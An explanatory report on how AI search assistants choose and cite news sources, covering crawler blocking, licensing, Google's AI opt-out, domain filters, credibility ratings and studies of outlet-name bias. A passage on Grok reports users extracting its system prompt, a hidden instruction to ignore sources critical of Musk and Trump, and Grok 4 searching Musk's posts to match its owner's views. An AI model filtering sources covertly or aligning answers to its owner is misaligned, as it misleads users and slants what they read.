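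The BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers too, but its robots.txt rule did not keep its journalism out of Perplexity's answers. In June 2025, the BBC threatened to sue the company for using its content without permission. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that many websites use for protection against bots, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Tobitt reports that Perplexity says it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawling companies, and that it has updated its agreements so that they respect the file as well.

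### Does a licence make an outlet more prominent?

OpenAI has a contract to pay the Guardian for using short, credited summaries and extracts of its journalism in ChatGPT. The Guardian was also ChatGPT's top source by a wide margin. IPPR says the role of such deals needs investigating. It warns that if licensed publications appear more prominently, smaller and local outlets could lose out because they are less likely to get a deal.

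The study is weak evidence that the licence caused the Guardian's lead. The Guardian also came first on Gemini, where its share of news links was higher than on ChatGPT, and a contract with OpenAI gives Google no reason to cite it. With 100 queries per tool, the margin of error on the answer shares is about ten percentage points, so the difference between 58% on ChatGPT and 53% on Gemini could be due to chance.

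The BBC led on the two tools where it appeared, and the Guardian led on the other two. A simpler explanation than a contract fits all four tools. The Guardian is a large national outlet with no website paywall, so it would be a natural replacement for the BBC with or without a contract. The *Sun* is also evidence against the contract explanation. Its owner, News Corp, signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024 that covers the paper, yet it appeared in just 1% of ChatGPT's answers.

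A licence may matter more to a newspaper that charges its readers. The *Financial Times*, which has a strict paywall and a 2024 deal with OpenAI, was ChatGPT's fourth most-used news source, well ahead of the *Telegraph*, which also has a paywall. This comparison is weak evidence because the two newspapers differ in many other ways. A proper test would run the same queries before and after an outlet signs a deal, and compare the results with those for similar outlets that didn't sign. IPPR took a single snapshot, and it notes that the sources AI tools cite "can change overnight".

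The terms of access also keep changing. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported in December 2026 that Apple is paying publishers for content in its Siri AI and that the *Wall Street Journal* now blocks bots by default.

### Blocked reporting arrives through copies

A newspaper can block a crawler only from its own website. News portals such as Yahoo and MSN republish articles under contract, and other sites copy or summarise them without one. If a portal doesn't block the crawler, an assistant can read the article there and credit the portal.

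Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published in March 2025. The researchers chose 20 publishers, some of which blocked AI crawlers and some of which had deals with AI companies, and took an excerpt from each of ten articles per publisher. They gave every excerpt to eight search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. The task should have been easy, because they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

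The tools often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer, and the paid versions were more confidently wrong than the free ones. They invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals. Several seemed to get around robots.txt, although a tool that identifies a blocked article may have found an open copy of it. Even when an AI company had paid to license an article, its tool could still cite it inaccurately and send readers to the wrong place.

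The results are now dated, because two of the eight tools were Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3, and the others have since changed their models. The task tested whether a tool could trace a known passage, which is different from choosing sources for an open question.

A more recent audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) covers similar ground but does not repeat the test. It examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok use Canadian journalism, and concluded that the outlet that produced an article gets neither traffic nor credit, whether the models read the article directly or rely on free alternatives. The answers linked to Canadian news sites but rarely named the newsrooms in the text.

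Copying can preserve a view that blocking would remove from an answer, so a missing outlet is poor evidence of a missing view. If ten newspapers blocked an assistant, it could still read their shared agency report on a minimum wage study on other sites. But some material is copied more than the rest. A striking finding will appear in dozens of rewrites, while the paragraph on its limitations, or a columnist's argument against it, may exist only on the original site. A rewrite can also keep an error that the original publisher has since corrected.

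### Opting out of Google's summaries

Until 2026, publishers had no practical way to opt out of Google's AI Overviews. They could limit the text that Google displayed from a page, but this also affected their ordinary search listings, which few news sites can do without.

On 3 June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to let publishers withhold content gathered for search from its generative AI. The CMA can set rules for Google's conduct because it designated the company in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search. The controls must cover training, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and grounding, both inside Google Search and in other products such as Gemini. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to withhold a single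 page, a directory or an entire site. Google may not respond by ranking a site lower or displaying it differently in the ordinary results. It must also attribute content clearly and tell publishers how users engage with their material in AI features.

The CMA gave Google nine months to comply in full. Google began testing a site-wide opt-out switch in June. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* states that sites that opt out will receive no traffic from its generative search features, and that opting out will not count as a ranking signal elsewhere. The order applies only in the UK, but Google opened the switch to sites worldwide on 31 August, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out decision*. Controls for single pages are due by 3 March 2027.

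The switch covers all of Google's generative search features, so a publisher cannot leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Several publishers and trade groups had asked for separate controls, partly because they feel obliged to appear in the overviews at the top of the results page. The CMA said it had not yet seen a convincing case for more granular controls.

Few publishers seem eager to opt out of Google's AI features. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Stuart Forrest, a former audience director at Bauer Media, said an opt-in system would have forced Google to prove the value of taking part. Instead, publishers are included by default and have to judge for themselves what they would lose by opting out. At first they could see how often their pages appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked on them. In November Chris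 Dicker, chief executive of the publisher Candr Media, said "everyone is holding off" until the click figures arrived.

Google released those figures worldwide shortly before the CMA's deadline of 3 December 2026, but they may not help publishers much in deciding whether to stay in AI answers. In Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*, an unnamed publishing executive says that clicks have little to do with the value of appearing in those answers. Publishers can sell that visibility to brands, which want to influence the wording of the answers. A publisher that does so has a reason to stay in even if no reader follows a link.

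If publishers stay in, the CMA's rules will change the sources of AI Overviews very little, though large outlets could still change them by leaving. The BBC supplied 41% of the news links in IPPR's sample of overviews. If it left, Google's summaries would probably look more like Gemini's answers, with another free national outlet as the most cited source. With page-level controls, a newspaper might leave its routine news reports open and withhold its investigations and analysis, which are expensive to produce and harder to find elsewhere. Google's summary could then cite the paper regularly without access to its most distinctive arguments.

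Another change planned for 2027 may unintentionally remove sites from live answers. Google, Microsoft's Bing, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to support a single robots.txt line that lets a site refuse AI training by all four at once. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google plans to treat that line as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has set Google-Extended separately. If a publisher objects only to training, its articles could then disappear from Gemini's answers unless it adds another line to allow them.

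## What do domain lists and credibility ratings remove?

Even when a publisher allows an assistant to access its pages, the company that runs the assistant, or a developer who builds a product with it, can exclude them. Either can do this with a list of websites, a reliability score for each website, or a written instruction to the model. Most of these filters apply to whole websites, so they can reduce the number of sources on one side of a dispute even if nothing in the filter refers to that dispute.

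### Lists of websites

A domain allowlist lists the only websites an assistant may use, and a blocklist lists those it may not. OpenAI's example allowlist for developers, for a question about how doctors use semaglutide to treat diabetes, has five entries: PubMed (an index of medical research), the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. That seems sensible for a question about treatment, but if the user asked whether insurers should pay for the drug, it would exclude newspapers, insurers and patient groups.

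The rules for Claude come from Anthropic's *Server tools*. Those for Perplexity come from TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, the documentation for a third-party programming library.

| Provider | Longest list | What an entry can match | Both lists at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains | A domain and its subdomains | The text implies not, but the example uses both |
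| Anthropic | The guide gives no maximum | A domain and its subdomains, a single subdomain, or a section of a site | No |
| Perplexity | 20 entries | A host name, a section of a site, or a whole ending such as .gov | No |

A single entry in a domain list can cover an entire top-level domain. A Perplexity allowlist of .gov and .edu would admit every US government agency and nearly every American university. It would exclude every trade union and employers' group, as well as nber.org, where economists post many of their working papers on the minimum wage.

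On Anthropic's system, a developer could use a domain list entry to block a newspaper's opinion section from searches and keep its news pages. But Claude has a separate tool for opening pages, and Anthropic says that entries with a path after the domain name never match anything there. Claude could therefore still open a blocked column if it had the address.

A list of 100 domains is very strict as an allowlist but very weak as a blocklist. The study of crawler rules by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues included 672 working misinformation sites, so a blocklist of 100 would cover only 15% of them. Blocking may also fail, though the evidence here is one developer's report about one model. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer reports that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests with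 GPT-5.4 mini.

Users won't normally know that a filter exists. OpenAI requires developers to display citations as prominent, clickable links, but that rule doesn't cover domain filters. The longer "sources" record lists the pages that the search consulted but omits those that the filter removed.

### How an outlet gets its score

To filter thousands of sites by reliability, a company needs credibility ratings, which score whole websites or outlets. NewsGuard, which the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, sells some of the best-known ratings. Its staff check each site against nine criteria and award either all the points for a criterion or none.

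| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge of the content | 5 |
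| Provides information about its writers | 5 |

According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site with 60 to 74 points is "credible with exceptions", and a site with fewer than 60 is unreliable.

The weights can put a site that publishes false content above one that doesn't. A news site that repeatedly publishes false content and gathers information carelessly would score 60 if it passed the other seven criteria. An economics blog that publishes nothing false and handles its evidence carefully would score 57.5 if it had no corrections policy, mixed news with opinion, and didn't disclose its owner, editor or writers. A filter set at 60 would keep the news site and remove the blog. These are extreme cases, and a site that keeps publishing false stories would probably fail other criteria too. But a quarter of the points are for disclosure, which is only indirect evidence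 of accuracy.

NewsGuard used to give sites a green mark for 60 points or more and a red one for less, which hid large differences. According to News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* (2019), *The New York Times* passed all nine criteria and Fox News failed three, but both had green marks. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* says the company now displays the score itself, which is more precise. A filter with a cutoff brings back the old division, since it excludes a site with 59 points but admits one with 60.

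Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings several of the studies above used, assesses political leaning as well as factual reporting. Its *About This Data* lists 9,850 active sources, rated from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The organization uses standard categories and weighted calculations, but acknowledges that rating bias "necessarily involves human judgment" and that there is no generally accepted formula for it.

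Anyone who builds a filter from these ratings has to separate political leaning from reliability, and it is easy to confuse the two. For example, the "reputable" group in the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues included only pro-science outlets and those near the political centre. That definition was reasonable for comparing crawler rules, but if an assistant used it as a filter, it would remove accurate outlets just for being further to the left or right.

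Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, starts by rating individual articles. Three analysts score each article, discuss any discrepancies, and average their scores. The company acknowledges that its own chart is biased. Rating articles is closer to what an assistant needs, but analysts can read only a small fraction of what outlets publish.

A credibility rating applies to a whole outlet, not to the particular claim an assistant uses. A newspaper's careful report on the minimum wage gets the same score as its careless report on vaccines.

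### Combining the raters

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings, including NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and Iffy, an index of unreliable sites. They found that experts generally agree on which news sites are better than others. If raters disagreed widely, the effect of a filter would depend on whose ratings it used.

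Lin and colleagues combined the six sets into one score for each of 11,520 websites. Many sites had ratings from only some of the raters, so the researchers first estimated the missing ratings from the available ones (imputation). They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that preserves the most variation between sites. When raters largely agree, a single score can hold most of the information in all six sets.

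This agreement makes it unlikely that the scores reflect only one company's preferences, but all the raters could share a preference. If they all favoured established newsrooms with a corrections page, they would agree closely and all mark down a careful new outlet.

Some of the judgement that goes into a combined credibility score is hard to see in the final data. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines several inputs to rate 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. One input, *Courrier International*, describes its sources in words, so an analyst converted the descriptions into numbers. According to Science Feedback, an outlet started at 0.75 and got 1 if its description included a phrase such as "newspaper of record". In the final dataset, these converted descriptions look the same as any other measurement.

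Even 24,000 domains are a tiny part of the web, and most citations in Yang's audit went to sites other than news outlets, so a filter needs a rule for unrated sites. Admitting them lets new propaganda sites through, while rejecting them may also exclude specialist blogs and university department sites.

### When a language model does the rating

Language models could fill the gaps, since they can rate a website in seconds. Yang and Menczer (2023) tested how well they do this in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, though the paper's current version covers nine models from 2024, made by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Yang and Menczer gave each model the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked it to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it lacked information about the site. They then compared the results with the combined ratings of Lin and colleagues.

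The models agreed with one another much more than with the human experts. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models share much of their training data and repeat its descriptions of outlets. If so, asking several models is a poor substitute for several independent opinions.

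Larger models more often declined to rate a site because they knew too little about it, while smaller ones made more plain errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

Yang and Menczer measured political skew on 2,683 sites with a known audience leaning by subtracting the experts' rating of each site from the model's. This keeps a model from appearing biased merely because it repeats the experts' higher ratings of left-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4 and o1-mini were the exceptions, although the abstract attributes the skew to all nine.

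It is hard to tell from this how many pages a model would wrongly exclude, because the researchers report test statistics instead of the average difference in rating, and with more than 2,000 sites even a small skew can be statistically significant. They also treat the experts' ratings as neutral, so if the experts were too hard on one side, the measured skew would be wrong by the same amount. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt) partly addresses this problem by comparing models with surveys of different political camps as well as with experts, but it covers only 47 outlets.

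The test also gave the models only a web address, whereas an assistant usually has the page's text, which could improve its judgement or mislead it. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found that three models of the same generation associate credibility with particular linguistic features. A model that relies on such cues could rate a false claim written in the style of a news agency as more credible than a true one in an angry blog post.

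### How 40% of the pages becomes 27%

Suppose a search returns 60 pages supporting position A and 40 supporting position B. The assistant then drops every page from a site below a credibility threshold, which leaves 90% of A's pages and 50% of B's.

| | Pages for A | Pages for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After the filter | 54 | 20 | 27% |

B has lost a third of its share, although no rule mentions B. If the assistant then picks three different pages at random, the chance that none of them includes B rises from 21% to 38%.

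As with publishers' blocking, only the ratio between the two pass rates affects B's share. A much stricter threshold that passed 45% of A's pages and 25% of B's would leave 37 pages, but B would still have 27% of them.

B may have lost pages because its sources are less reliable. If half of its 40 pages come from sites that invent statistics or copy one another, B's original 40% share overstated its support, and the filter corrected the error. An assistant that restored those 20 pages for balance would then give its readers worse information.

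The other explanation is that B's sources score low for reasons unrelated to their evidence, in which case the filter removes good evidence. B's supporters may publish on small sites with no named editor. Their one well-known outlet may have lost points for its health coverage, so the filter also removes its sound economics reporting. Or the raters may find B implausible and judge its outlets more harshly.

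The pass rates are the same under either explanation, so the only way to choose between them is to read the pages. Researchers could sample pages from both sides, hide the outlets' names, and have specialists check the main claims. If 30% of B's rejected pages contained a serious error, against 5% of the pages that passed, the filter would be removing less reliable pages, as intended. If the error rates were about equal, it would be rejecting B's pages without good reason. Both explanations could easily be partly right, with 15 bad pages among the 20 and a strong study among the other five.

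### The dispute over NewsGuard

The political argument over NewsGuard is largely about which of these explanations is right. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, reports that several right-of-centre critics accuse the company of favouring traditional newspapers and marking down conservative outlets. NewsGuard denies this. After NewsGuard rated Breitbart untrustworthy, Breitbart responded with articles about the company's alleged Democratic connections. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission two months later, wrote to Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their dealings with NewsGuard, which he described as part of a "censorship cartel".

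NewsGuard has critics on the left too. CovertAction Magazine, which opposes US foreign policy, objects to a company deciding what counts as disinformation, and notes that the Pentagon paid NewsGuard $750,000. That contract, for a catalogue of false stories spreading online, is a reason to ask about NewsGuard's independence, but it isn't evidence that the government influenced any website's score.

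NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and apply equally to every outlet. It also points out that Crovitz, one of its leaders, is a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* who wrote a conservative opinion column there. Its list of reliable sites includes opinion sites from across the political spectrum, and the libertarian magazine *Reason* is a partner in its new chatbot.

Criteria that never mention politics can still disadvantage one side more, as in the example of A and B, so their wording doesn't prove that the ratings are neutral. Lower scores for conservative outlets don't prove bias either, because those outlets might publish more false stories. The founders' politics are weak evidence about the thousands of separate decisions their staff make.

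NewsGuard originally found that the *Daily Mail*'s website repeatedly published false content and used deceptive headlines. After a *Daily Mail* executive complained, NewsGuard reviewed and reversed both findings, admitting "We made a mistake," as quoted by Nieman Lab. Those two criteria are now worth 32 points together. NewsGuard deserves credit for hearing complaints and correcting itself in public. But a 32-point change could decide whether a filter admits a major newspaper, and small outlets may lack an executive with the time to contest a rating.

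An outlet can also raise its NewsGuard score without changing its reporting. The company's founders told Nieman Lab that more than 500 sites had improved their practices under NewsGuard's criteria. Nieman Lab described these sites as having added some extra information to their websites.

The best evidence for the ratings is a 2019 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, which Yang and Menczer describe. Ordinary people's ratings of news sources followed their own politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with experts' ratings. This makes it harder to argue that expert ratings in general are just one party's opinion. It doesn't show that the ratings are fair to every outlet, or that a low-rated outlet is wrong on a particular question.

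### A label or a filter?

NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its ratings now appear inside ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google have not adopted the ratings, which appear through a browser extension that the user has to install and that costs $4.95 a month after a free trial. The extension displays a score beside each source the chatbot cites. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to use maximum caution.

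A credibility score labels sources without filtering them. It appears after ChatGPT has chosen its pages and written the answer, so the positions in the answer stay the same. One advantage is that readers can see the label and disagree with it, but pages that ChatGPT didn't cite get no label.

A month later, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which draws its answers only from 12,000 publishers that the company rates as generally reliable. That allowlist is 120 times as long as the one OpenAI offers developers. It includes local news sites, newsletters, think tanks, hospitals and universities as well as large newspapers.

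NewsGuard has rated more than 36,000 sources, about 24,000 more than the chatbot uses, but it did not necessarily reject the rest as unreliable. The larger figure probably includes sources the chatbot would have no use for, since NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* says the ratings also cover television, podcasts and social media. NewsGuard says it trained the chatbot with 41 editorial safeguards, some of them meant to make it report all sides of a story. These are the company's claims about a product it sells, and only an independent test could show which positions are missing from the 12,000 publishers.

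NewsGuard also lists AI providers among the users of its ratings. It doesn't name them there or say whether they use the scores to exclude pages, rank pages or do something else.

### Filters written as instructions

A company can also filter sources by telling the model what to trust. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of a research request about semaglutide's effect on healthcare systems, with an instruction to prioritise reliable, up-to-date sources such as peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and pharmaceutical earnings reports. This list of reliable sources includes manufacturers' accounts of their own sales but omits insurers and patient groups. The model may still use those sources because, unlike an allowlist, an instruction to prioritise some sources doesn't exclude the rest.

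A short instruction can change how a model rates sources, even if it does not mention any outlet. When Yang and Menczer told each model that it identified as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. When they told each model that it identified as a Democrat, eight favoured left-leaning ones.

The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users got Grok 3 to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. One instruction was to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it.

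That instruction was more selective than a domain blocklist, which removes a newspaper's articles on every subject. It targeted only pages that made a particular claim about two people. When asked whether Musk spreads misinformation, an assistant that followed it would have excluded pages supporting one answer and kept pages supporting the other.

In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. By July, xAI was instructing Grok to look for sources representing all parties when it analysed current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The prompt added that Grok didn't need to repeat this assumption to the user. Looking for sources from all parties could widen the range of views in an answer. The assumption about media bias means discounting one kind of source, and readers wouldn't know about it unless they looked up the prompt. It is unclear how much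 these instructions changed Grok's citations, since the prompts show only what xAI asked for.

A model can also develop this behavior without an instruction. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, Grok searched X, Elon Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. He guessed that the model did it because it had information about who owned the company that made it.

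Days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. When users asked Grok for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Grok did this when asked for its own view, so the behaviour is weak evidence of how it chose sources for questions about topics such as employment statistics. Grok's models and prompts have also changed since 2025.

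### What developers disclose

Outsiders could examine the July instruction because xAI had published it. Other developers describe their source rules mostly in general terms. OpenAI refers to "multiple factors", and Google and Microsoft give broad ranking criteria. Anthropic says that Claude's filtering code keeps only relevant information, but the company doesn't define relevance for questions on which people disagree.

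Yang and Menczer note that leaked system prompts suggest popular models choose sources for credibility as well as relevance and freshness. The providers have not confirmed this, and it is unclear how a model applies a word like "credible". If it relies on what it learned in training, the political skew in the 2024 ratings could affect which pages it chooses, even though the company never drew up a list.

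OpenAI says that if someone using its developer tools leaves out the list of allowed domains, "No domain filter is applied." This describes the developer's own setting, not whether OpenAI excludes or demotes any websites in ChatGPT.

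## Which of the retrieved pages does the model use and cite?

Even after filtering, an assistant usually has more pages than it cites. The language model determines which of them shape the answer, and providers publish no rule for this step. Researchers therefore give a model two or more texts, change one feature, such as the order or the outlet's name, and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

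### Pages that resemble the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real web pages on both sides. They then gave each model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and told it to answer only from the text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

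Relevance to the question had the largest effect. In four of the five models, paragraphs with embeddings closer to the question's won more often. The researchers also tested edits to the paragraphs. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question, and then stated the question, raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral made no difference or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

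If a user asks about the minimum wage, the model could therefore choose a blog post that opens with the user's question over a well-referenced review that never uses that wording. Search ranking already favors pages that resemble the query, so such pages would have an advantage in both retrieval and selection.

All five models date from 2023. Newer models may depend less on a page's resemblance to the question, because GPT-4, the most capable of the five, was the exception to this pattern. The test also required a yes or no answer, whereas an assistant can describe both sides, which would sometimes have been better. For example, one page placed coral snakes in Africa and another placed them in the southern United States, and both were right because the first was describing Old World species.

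Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate each paragraph's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, but the ratings had little relation to the win rates. This is a reason for caution about Yang and Menczer's credibility ratings, which also came from asking models for a score rather than observing their choices.

### Order, repetition and track record

Later tests looked more closely at who supplied the information. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, building or organisation, each in its own table. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, while private individuals and social media accounts had the least. Newspapers with a larger circulation also had more influence than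 smaller ones.

When the social media table appeared twice, this order reversed, and all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The shift averaged 34 percentage points when two different accounts supplied the copies, and 30 points when both copies came from the same account. When the researchers printed the table once and named both accounts above it, the shift was only 6 points. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text, and naming a second account had little effect.

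Three reprints of one agency report on job losses could therefore outweigh a single official estimate. Schuster and colleagues told the models not to let simple repetition influence their choice, which helped but usually wasn't enough. Further training of one small model, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. An assistant could also remove duplicates before the model reads the pages, but that is harder on the web than in this test because rewrites of a story differ in their wording.

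Those models were from 2024 and 2025 and had to pick an answer without reasoning first. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, on 500 fictional cases in which sources could disagree. In one test, two observers gave conflicting reports, and the model received a record of how often each had been right before. The researchers swapped the two records and counted how often the model changed sides. In other tests, they changed the order of the text or whether the reports rested on separate observations. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points, regardless of direction.

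| Model | Track records swapped | Separate or shared observations | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

A model can identify the more reliable source and still not rely on it. When asked directly, all six models identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. GPT-6 Sol always followed that source, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use the record at all.

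Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports had separate origins and barely to track records, while GPT-6 Sol did the reverse. One possible reason is that a model that always follows the better track record cannot respond to anything else. A finding about one version of an assistant may therefore not hold for the next.

Order had little effect on most of the newer commercial models, but it shifted the choices of two older open models by about 40 points. The cases contained only a few reports, so the results don't show whether order matters when a model has dozens of web pages in its input.

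### One event, two outlets

Web pages don't include a record of the outlet's accuracy, so a model has to judge the outlet by its name and whatever it learned about it in training. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the name affects which page a model cites.

Their dataset, AllSides-2024, comes from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from across the political spectrum. It contains 1,340 questions about 2024 news, each paired with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The articles come from 169 outlets, and the passages average 89 words. The researchers chose 2024 so the models were unlikely to have seen the articles in training. GPT-4o wrote each question to be answerable from either article. In a sample of 50 pairs, human annotators judged the two passages equally relevant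 94% of the time.

Each model received both passages, each ending with its outlet's name, and had to write an answer that cited exactly one. One question asked how many jobs the US economy had added in December and what the unemployment rate was. CNN Business and Fox Business both reported 216,000 jobs and a rate of 3.7%, so the model could give the same answer citing either one.

Dai and colleagues summarised the choices in a Citation Preference Index:

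(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

A score of 0 means an even split, and 100 means that every citation went to the left-leaning outlet. All five models scored above zero, from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o scored 9.2. The paper describes the top score as a 10.64% higher likelihood of citing left-leaning sources, but this understates the difference, because a score of 10.64 means about 55 citations to left-leaning outlets for every 45 to right-leaning ones, or 24% more.

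The larger model scored higher than the smaller one in both the GPT-4o and the Qwen pairs.

The researchers also applied the same index to six retrievers, the programs that rank pages before a model reads them. BM25, the keyword method, scored 0.8, and the five embedding-based retrievers scored between −2.8 and 1.6. Swapping the outlets' names changed a retriever's score by less than two points, so most of the lean on these evenly matched pairs came from the language model that picked the citation.

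### The name or the text?

Articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differ in their wording as well as in the outlet's name. To separate the effects of the two, Dai and colleagues repeated the test without the outlets' names, and then with the names swapped, so that CNN's passage carried Fox's name and Fox's carried CNN's.

Swapping the names reverses the name's effect on the score but leaves the text's effect unchanged. Half the difference between the scores with real and swapped names is therefore roughly the effect of the name, and half their sum is roughly the effect of the text.

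| Model | Real names | No names | Names swapped | Effect of name | Effect of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

If this division is right, the effect of the text should be close to the score without names, and the two are within one point of each other for every model.

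Dai and colleagues conclude that the models prefer outlets known as left-leaning, rather than left-leaning text. That describes the Llama and Qwen models well. In GPT-4o-mini, the outlet's name and the text had nearly equal effects, and in GPT-4o the text had the larger effect. GPT-4o still cited the left-leaning outlet's article more often even when it carried a right-leaning outlet's name.

A second experiment supports their explanation of why names matter. The researchers asked the models to classify articles as left or right. GPT-4o was correct 64% of the time when given only the text, compared with 50% for guessing, and 99.8% of the time when given only the outlet's name. The other models showed the same gap.

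But a model that recognises an outlet's politics may still choose it for another reason, such as its reputation, which may also differ between the outlets in each pair. Yang and Menczer's work, described above, suggests that expert raters score left-leaning sites higher on average, so a model that had learned those reputations would also favour left-leaning names. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of outlets with equal reliability ratings and different politics.

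The question's wording affected the score far more than the outlet's name did. In another version of the test, GPT-4o wrote each question from only one of the two articles, so the question took on that side's slant. GPT-4o-mini scored 19.4 on left-leaning questions and −13.1 on right-leaning ones, a difference of 33 points. Swapping the outlets' names with neutral questions moved its score by less than 8. Across the five models, the question's slant moved the score by 31 to 50 points, and swapping names moved it by 6 to 14. The slanted questions were closer in meaning to the article they came from, which fits Wan and colleagues' finding about relevance.

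Dai and colleagues say that the outlet's name had the same influence under slanted questions, but their figures are less consistent than that. With right-leaning questions, the real names shifted GPT-4o-mini and Llama slightly towards the right-leaning outlets. In those two models, the influence of names seems to have depended partly on the user's slant.

Dai and colleagues also tried instructing the models to be neutral. One instruction told them to keep their answers and citations unbiased, and another told them to analyse each source's possible political bias first. The lean to the left grew in nearly all cases. Removing the sources' names reduced it, but the researchers advise against that because a name also helps a model tell an established newspaper from an unreliable site.

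These scores don't show how a real assistant would lean. The models were given two equally relevant passages and could cite only one, so even a weak preference could decide the result. An assistant that can cite both outlets doesn't have to choose between them. The models are also old and small by current standards.

### Other tests of outlet names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in a larger test. For each of 3,855 events from AllSides, twelve models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, chose between three articles, one each from the left, centre and right. Showing the outlets' names shifted the choices towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models chose a right-leaning story more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Smaller models had weaker preferences. As before, telling the models not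 to favour any source did little or made the lean stronger.

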